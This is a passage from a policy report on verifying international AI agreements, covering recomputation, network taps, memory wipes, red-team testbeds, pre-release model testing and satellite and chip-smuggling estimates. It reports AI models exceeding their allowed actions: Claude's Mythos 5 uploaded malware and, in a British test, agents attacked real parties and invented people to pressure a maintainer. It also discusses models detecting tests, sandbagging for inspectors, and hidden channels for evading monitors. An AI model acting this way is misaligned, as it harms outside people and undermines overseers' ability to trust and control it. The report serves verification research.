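DiFR allows for variation in outputs and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced them. According to MIRI, it can detect whether the operator ran a version of the model whose weights had been rounded to save memory. It is therefore well suited to checking which model is running, but closing the hidden channel requires exact reproduction. Cankaya argues that the operator can make this possible by recording the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is divided among chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. He has written a program that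 reproduces the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion weights, but it is not yet efficient. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives the same results at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a recomputation prototype that deals with the problem at the May 2026 AViD workshop, organized by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organizers' summary, gives no performance figures for the prototype. Many of the discussions concerned proving which version of a model is running. The organizers think current methods can do this, and developers have their own reasons to want it, since it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Companies have much less reason to pay for proof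 that a cluster is doing nothing else, which the agreement between the two rival states would need.

### Taps and computers that neither side has to trust

A host would worry that a foreign tap was sending out more than hashes, and a verifier would not rely on a tap that the host had built. Examining the tap's chips would not be enough to reassure either side. MIRI cites researchers who hid a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

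The Oxford fingerprinting design and the MIRI architecture both avoid the problem with optical splitters, which are strands of glass fused together so that light in one fiber continues into two. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope. One splitter gives the host a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out. The host calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice any extra data. The host's equipment then forwards the hashes at regular intervals, in case the tap was hiding a message in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the host hasn't changed the hashes on the way.

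In the Oxford design, published in April 2026, this equipment forms part of a gateway between the data center and the outside world. An operator could hide data in network packet fields that software can fill more or less freely, so the gateway overwrites those fields. In some cases it uses random numbers that the two sides generate together, as they could when choosing racks to inspect. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule.

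Some hidden channels would remain. An operator could pretend that a server had failed halfway through an answer and use the stopping point as a signal. At normal failure rates, a site with 200,000 chips could send only about a thousand bits a day this way, which is negligible compared with what it could send through the answers themselves. The design does not limit secret data coming in, and it assumes that guards and shielding have blocked every other way for data to leave the building, including radio signals and power lines.

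Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with modified network switches, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. But those switches had a single owner who trusted them. The paper suggests a demonstration with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, at an estimated cost of about a small engineering team for a few months.

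MIRI's architecture adds the sealed computers that do the rechecking. They would sit inside the host's data center, possibly in as few as three racks. At least three separate systems would each run the same check, with one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless they agreed.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that nobody can fully vet. Cankaya proposes letting a simple trusted computer control them. It gives the chips the question but withholds the answer that the operator claims the model gave. Rigged chips then can't copy the answer and can match it only by doing the calculation correctly.

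This room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site because equipment chosen by the verifier handles the host's weights and customer data there. Even a disagreement among the three systems can leak information, because a machine could be rigged to give a wrong answer and the verifier would learn one bit from the missing result. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults they will accept.

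Cankaya hopes the whole system would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants it to use existing parts, so that states could install it within weeks or months. No test has yet shown that the system can meet these goals. Cankaya is also the Oxford paper's first author, so the similarity between the two designs is not independent support for either.

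### Erasing a server's memory

Taps record what enters and leaves a server, but an operator could keep a partly trained model in the server's memory and train it a little more whenever the server was idle. If the verifier could force the operator to erase everything on the server from time to time, this secret work would be lost.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports on experiments with a method that does not require trust in the operator's hardware. The verifier sends the server a short random starting value. From this, the server calculates a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones, and stores them until its memory is full. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. A server that stored the numbers can look each one up, but one that kept other data in that location would have to recalculate the number, which should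 make it miss the deadline.

Amodo's test processor can do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in a thousandth of a second, so the engineers arranged the numbers so that replacing a missing number takes at least 65,536 steps. A host with somewhat faster hardware could overcome that margin. Amodo thinks a real data center network would allow a shorter deadline, which would widen the margin again.

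A server could also cheat by fetching the missing number from a neighbor. MIRI estimates that this would take one or two millionths of a second on a fast internal network, well within the deadline. So either all the connected machines must be full at the same time, or someone must disconnect them from each other.

Amodo first erased a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached drive. It then ran tests on an H200 server and a separate storage drive, and used the results to estimate times for the newer Nvidia GB200.

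| What is erased | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 gigabytes of memory, before improvements to the method | 61 hours | Calculated from measured processor speed |
| All the working memory in one GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| One storage drive of 1 terabyte | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| A GB200 system including 15 terabytes of storage | About 24 hours | Scaled up from the single drive |

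The first method was slow because the server had to calculate about 2,000 numbers for each one it could safely use. Splitting the memory into small sections removed most of that work. Storage drives are now the bottleneck. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second.

These times largely determine how often a verifier could ask for a wipe. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up 0.4% of the operator's computing time, and a daily one 3%. A weekly wipe of 24 hours would take up 14%, which few operators would accept. Amodo plans to test writing to several drives at once. If the 15 terabytes were spread over 15 drives like the one it tested, and all could run at full speed together, the wipe would take about an hour and a half. Amodo is also considering data centers that keep storage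 away from the AI chips. Operators would then have to erase only the servers' working memory, though someone would still need to control which files they loaded from storage afterwards.

A wipe also can't erase all of a machine's memory, because the program doing the erasing needs some for itself. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gigabyte per machine. That is far too little for a large model, but about 700 machines together could hold all of DeepSeek-R1's weights at one byte per weight. Amodo has also not yet worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

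Amodo corrected the first wipe times it published because they did not account for part of the security requirement. None of the reported tests included an operator trying to preserve data through a wipe, so the tests measured the method's speed, and the case for its security is theoretical.

### Lucid's testbed

In Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the attack is the main purpose of the project. The site is a government-funded research institute, which Lucid doesn't name, with clusters that serve domestic users. Lucid plans to add its equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each while they continue to do real work. The project runs for 18 months and begins with three claims:

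| Claim | Main evidence | Published target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are running | A hardware identity for each server, checked against its audited location | Detect an unauthorized move |
| How the operator uses them | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Estimate computing from power to within 10%, and detect traffic above agreed limits |
| Which model they have loaded | Attestation by the processors | None specific to this claim |

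A small control board starts up before the rest of the server, checks the server's built-in software and identity, and signs the power readings. The main processors then attest to the software and the model they have loaded. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic record how much data moves, without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares all this evidence with the job list and issues a receipt. Each receipt includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting one would leave a visible break in the chain.

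Lucid's idea is that a false job list would have to agree with several kinds of evidence. Attestation is probably the weakest kind for a treaty between rivals, because it requires trust in the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. The AViD organizers also warn that it gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. MIRI's architecture doesn't depend on attestation, but Lucid's system handles much less confidential data. As a result, Lucid's receipts alone wouldn't be enough to rerun a customer's request. Lucid intends to develop recomputation separately and let red teams attack that as well.

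Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it, without showing Lucid the test plan beforehand. The attacks will include swapping components, forging attestations, falsifying power readings, opening hidden network routes and physically tampering with the equipment. Lucid promises to fix every flaw rated high or critical. It also says that the two parties will agree on publication rules before testing starts, and that failures will be published along with successes. This matters because a company might otherwise prefer not to disclose that its product had failed.

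The test is more realistic because the institute is both host and attacker. In a real agreement, the data center's operator is the party most likely to cheat, and it has physical access, knowledge of the site and plenty of time. The British and Norwegian hosts of the warhead exercises had the same advantages but were not instructed to use them to cheat. The more skilled the red team is, the more we would learn from a failed attack. Milton thinks serious tests need experience of cyber operations at the level of a national intelligence agency. He has proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute try to disguise training as inference on pilots such as his own.

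Lucid's targets are less demanding than they may appear. A 10% error on 16 chips equals the work of 1.6 chips, but on a cluster of 100,000 it equals the work of 10,000, which could hide a large training run. Random errors would mostly cancel out across so many chips, but a consistent error would not, as American seismologists found with Soviet nuclear tests. The accuracy target also applies to tests against benchmarks, not to cases where the operator is falsifying the readings. For moved chips and excess traffic, the plan sets no required detection rate or limit on false alarms, so even a clear success would be hard to turn into a detection probability.

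Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the network path and ensuring that they were installed correctly.

Lucid Computing also has a cage in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California. Its *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of the cage if they publish what they learn. The cage contains one cabinet, with no guarantee of AI chips and no network suitable for training. Researchers could not study AI workloads at scale there, but they could practice fitting taps, tracing cables and working within a real site's access rules, all of which a team would need to rehearse before a mock inspection.

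### How far the field has got

Amodo publishes a status report that grades progress on the parts of a recomputation system, and Lucid summarizes the grades in its testbed plan. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but almost nothing else needed for a working installation has. Amodo rates four areas as not on track: the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

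Both firms benefit if governments see these gaps as urgent. Still, the grades reflect poorly on work that Amodo does itself, and they match what others in the field say. The Oxford paper calls for tests on real hardware and attacks by specialists. The program for the May workshop, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, included the research question of how to evaluate verification systems against evasion and spoofing. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on the subject full time, which makes the slow progress less surprising.

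MIRI proposes a test that a red team could repeat on every prototype. The team would try to run undeclared work on monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out of the building. Neither Amodo nor Lucid has reported such a test yet.

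## Testing models before release as a rehearsal for checks between states

Recomputation can show that a data center is running the model its operator declared. The two rival states in the example would also have to agree that the model was permissible, so someone would have to test it. Its developer would be reluctant to hand it to a foreign government. Government institutes and independent groups already test unreleased models under terms meant to protect developers' secrets. They have had more practice at this than at any other part of AI verification, though nearly always with developers who agreed to take part.

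### How governments test an unreleased model

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of this testing. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in 2024, which continue on updated terms. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

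Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the testers want to know what it could do for someone who gets around them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The developer decides whether to change anything in response to the findings. NIST's announcement doesn't set a minimum testing time or require the findings to be published.

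Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar access. To test hacking skills, it puts an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, into a simulated computer network and gives it a task such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a test that went wrong in July 2026, says that developers let the institute turn off the filters that normally block such work.

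Testing before release usually has a deadline. Under a US executive order of June 2026, companies may supply a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before they release it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at this late stage miss some of the worst risks, because a company may have been using the model internally for months. However, OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release, in a survey reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

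### Joint tests and why scores differ

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the companies released them. The institutes examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards and succeeded in most cases.

The two institutes used different hacking tests, and o1 beat the best comparison model on only one of them. On the American set of 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British set, o1 solved 36% of the challenges at "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best comparison model. The samples were also small. If the 40 American challenges were a random draw from all those the testers might have chosen, a score of 45% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points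 either way. Under a treaty that restricted any model scoring above 40%, the two sides could therefore dispute whether o1 should be restricted.

An international network of AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, ran three joint exercises to compare methods:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
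| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu, covering five kinds of harm |
| Mid-2025 | A mix of open and closed models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

In the first exercise, the institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's score. In the second, safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and grades given by AI systems did not always match those given by humans. The third exercise focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores.

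The number of attempts a model is given can change the verdict. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. An inspector who counts only the first attempt and one who counts the best of ten could honestly disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Even a modest exchange of testing practices between the United States and China would run into details like this.

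The network's exercises are good practice for writing a shared protocol. But they give much less practice at protecting secrets, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 several developers began letting independent evaluators see how they train and use their models. METR, a nonprofit research group, began a pilot in February at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators also received company equipment and workspace.

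*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under an earlier agreement, assessed an August document. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

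The first report under closer access shows how much the power to redact still matters. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

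A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the information could help other developers move faster. White, who heads the company's British office, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

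The British government is friendly, and its own institute tests Anthropic's models. A rival government would be even less likely to see the evidence and would have to rely on the judgment of an American nonprofit. It is still useful to require inspection reports to disclose what the host removed, because readers can at least tell which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November, each with a limited task:

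| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

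Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program fell short.

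Some of the rules would suit an inspection. OpenAI's protocol provides for a secure room on site, a way to resolve disputes and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Apollo's agreement also covers interviews, in which an employee may be mistaken or reveal a secret. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Inspectors at a data center could use the same rule, although a hostile host might refuse to confirm anything.

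Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo's pilot partly meets this need by starting from four stated claims, such as that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. But such a claim is much harder to check than whether a nuclear test exceeded 150 kilotons.

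### Testing a model without seeing it

Two states might each want to test the other's models without handing over their own weights or revealing their test questions. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, presented an approach at the workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*. In this approach, the tester does not receive the model or share its questions with the developer.

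Confidential computing is one way to do this. Both sides first inspect a program that will run the test and release only an agreed result. The program runs in a protected part of a computer, which proves to each side that nobody has changed the code. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The program decrypts both, runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest. This setup is an information barrier like the one Britain and Norway built for plutonium.

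A test score reveals very little information: a test with 200 questions has 201 possible scores, so a score gives less than 8 bits, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bytes. But the tester would learn more by repeating the test with slightly different questions, so the two sides would have to agree on the number of runs.

Testers often find problems by reading what a model did, but the secrecy would let them see only a number. They could miss a faulty question or a model that had cheated, unless the agreed program also checked for such things.

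Today's hardware is another limit. According to the workshop's organizers, current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the largest models and, like attestation, depends on trust in the chip designer. A neutral computer like the one in the Oxford scheme would reduce the need for that trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it, might eventually remove that need. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

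### Consent and the model that nobody tested

The American testing agreements depend on the developer's consent. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would instead require developers of the most capable models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. The agency could advise a developer but could not block a release.

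The law firm King & Spalding thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. It also notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency needs more time or the developer disputes the results. A developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, the fine would come to $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily pay. If a state refused access to another state, there would be no court to impose even this fine.

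Even a cooperative developer can fine-tune a model between the test and release, or keep a more capable version for its own use. Companies have commercial reasons to release roughly what they tested, but a state hiding a military model would have a strong incentive to submit a harmless one. The verifier would therefore need a cryptographic commitment to the weights it tested, and could then use recomputation to check that the data center was running them. So far, pilots of recomputation and tests of unreleased models have been separate projects. A trial that combined them would be more informative about an interstate agreement than either alone.

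### Testing Chinese models without permission

The United States has also tested models from a rival country without its cooperation. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can download them and test them however they like. CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of the three were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

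This kind of testing reveals nothing to the developer beforehand and gives the tester full access to the weights, but it works only for models that the developer chooses to publish. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Outsiders could check that estimate against other released models, but not against any models that DeepSeek or its American competitors had kept private.

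The Chinese government would also give the results little weight. CAISI's agreements with American companies are partly meant to help the US government understand international competition in AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek findings as proof of an American lead. The results may well be right, but China would probably want its own experts to run the tests, or at least to agree on them first.

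### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a warhead, an AI model might recognize signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A model that behaves well only when it detects such signs could pass an inspection and cause harm afterwards. A government could also train its models to score badly on any question that looked like a foreign inspector's.

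Four incidents at Anthropic involved nearly the reverse problem. Claude models in hacking exercises were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that one of them, Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a real public code library, and fifteen real systems installed the software. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. In the replays, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

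Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about what it implies for the real world. Anthropic had found no sign of behavior this serious in its tests before release.

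An inspector should therefore not rely on a model's test scores, or on its own account of what it believed. Records of how the model behaved in ordinary use would help, because ordinary use is harder to mistake for a test. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will look for misconduct during internal use as well as in tests. A rival state would be much less willing than OpenAI to share such records, because they would show what its engineers and armed forces were working on.

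### The British incident of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a hacking exercise with seven models. When staff reviewed the 122 runs, they found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, spread across ten runs. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

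AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on July 25, and nobody had set up live monitoring. AISI now plans to add it and to require a specific reason for allowing internet access. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its account. It published the account on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

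The episode was embarrassing for an institute and two developers that trust each other. If inspectors were testing a rival state's model and it attacked computers in a third country, the victim might reasonably suspect either government of ordering the attack. The two states would need to agree beforehand on how to isolate the test, who could stop it, and how quickly they must inform each other and anyone affected. Developers have started to write some of these rules. Anthropic now has requirements for outside testers who want to run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

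Testers can also be targets because of what they hold. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

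## Tracking data centers and chips from public information

American officials could test DeepSeek's models without permission because the company had published them. Outsiders can also study a large data center without permission because it is hard to hide. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers more land than 450 soccer fields and requires a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Private researchers now use public information to estimate the size of such sites and the number of restricted AI chips that reach China. Their work gives some idea of what a state could learn about a rival without its consent.

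Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own remote monitoring. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists visual and infrared satellite imaging and monitoring electricity use, including through grid data obtained by espionage. States can do all this without an agreement, but a treaty could help by banning interference with the other side's monitoring, as START did. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan inspections.

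A major power has spies and better satellites than private researchers have. However, most of the public work concerns American sites, where permits and company statements reveal much that a rival state might keep secret.

### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites mainly through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

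Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Free, low-resolution images are taken often enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The researchers sometimes add video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is running and what equipment it uses.

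Air quality permits provide a separate estimate of a data center's power. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so operators normally need a permit that lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup.

Cooling equipment also indicates a data center's power, because chips turn electricity into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

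### From 100 megawatts to a number of chips

Suppose an analyst concludes that a large cloud company's site can draw 100 megawatts at its peak. Epoch AI's method turns this into a number of chips in three steps:

1. Remove the power for cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a large cloud company's site draws 1.2 times as much as its computing equipment alone, which leaves 100 / 1.2 = 83 megawatts. For other operators it assumes 1.4.
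2. Find the power per installed chip. Each AI chip in Nvidia's GB200 system can draw about 1.2 kilowatts. Other processors, memory and networking multiply this by 1.74, giving 2.09 kilowatts.
3. Divide 83 megawatts by 2.09 kilowatts, which gives about 40,000 chips.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated to have about 40,000 chips, the 80% range is therefore roughly 28,500 to 56,000. An operator could add 5,000 undeclared chips without moving the site outside that range, and those chips could matter in a large training run if combined with others.

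The range also assumes that the analyst knows which chips are inside, but usually they have to infer this from who owns the site and which chips the owner was buying shortly before it opened. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. It lists Abilene at 824 megawatts of computing power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 83 megawatts in the example would support about 103,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, they would support only about 40,000, because Huawei's chips need more power for the same work.

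### How accurate are the estimates?

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

In two cases the researchers obtained a site's true cooling capacity, and their model's estimate was almost exactly right. When they compared the model with other figures, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. These results are encouraging, but the errors were larger at first, and the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be at a new site.

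At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the error because the estimate was absurd, and might have missed an error of 30%.

Using several sources helps. For each building at Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model privately.

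### A Chinese site from above

The Huawei site is at Horinger, near Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces its construction from October 2023, when builders began clearing land for three zones. Only two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI work. This suggests that satellite images can sometimes distinguish AI data centers from other kinds if the cooling equipment is outdoors, which Scher and Thiergart had doubted. However, the cooling only shows what a building could hold.

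Visual clues in satellite images showed when each building started running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so moving fan blades leave colored traces. The researchers saw these traces at one building in June 2025 and at another in May 2026, when cars were also parked outside. By August 2026 they judged that three buildings were operating, with 170 megawatts of computing power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

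However, Huawei and the local government had not tried to hide the site. The researchers could use an official notice that one building was complete, a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%, and a report that the next building could hold 100,000 chips. None of this information would be public for a secret military site. Nobody outside Huawei and the Chinese government is likely to know how close the estimate is.

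### Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved

A building's power limits how many chips it can run, but a verifier would also want to know how many chips the country has in total. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on chip tracking to enforce its limits on training, so chips missing from the first inventory could undermine the treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Estimating how many have arrived anyway is a harder test than counting the fans on a data center in Texas, because smugglers hide their shipments.

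CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate for 2024 partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100 chips, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, then lowers the total to account for false allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers.

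| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
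| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale method follows the one CNAS used.

The diversion method has its own evidence, but its estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, most likely about 25%, a figure it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were genuine, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and about 3 million at 10%.

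Trade records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem. Records like these can prove that a route exists but reveal little about how many chips pass along it.

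### What the court cases have confirmed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of diversions. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown in court where the other 50,000 are.
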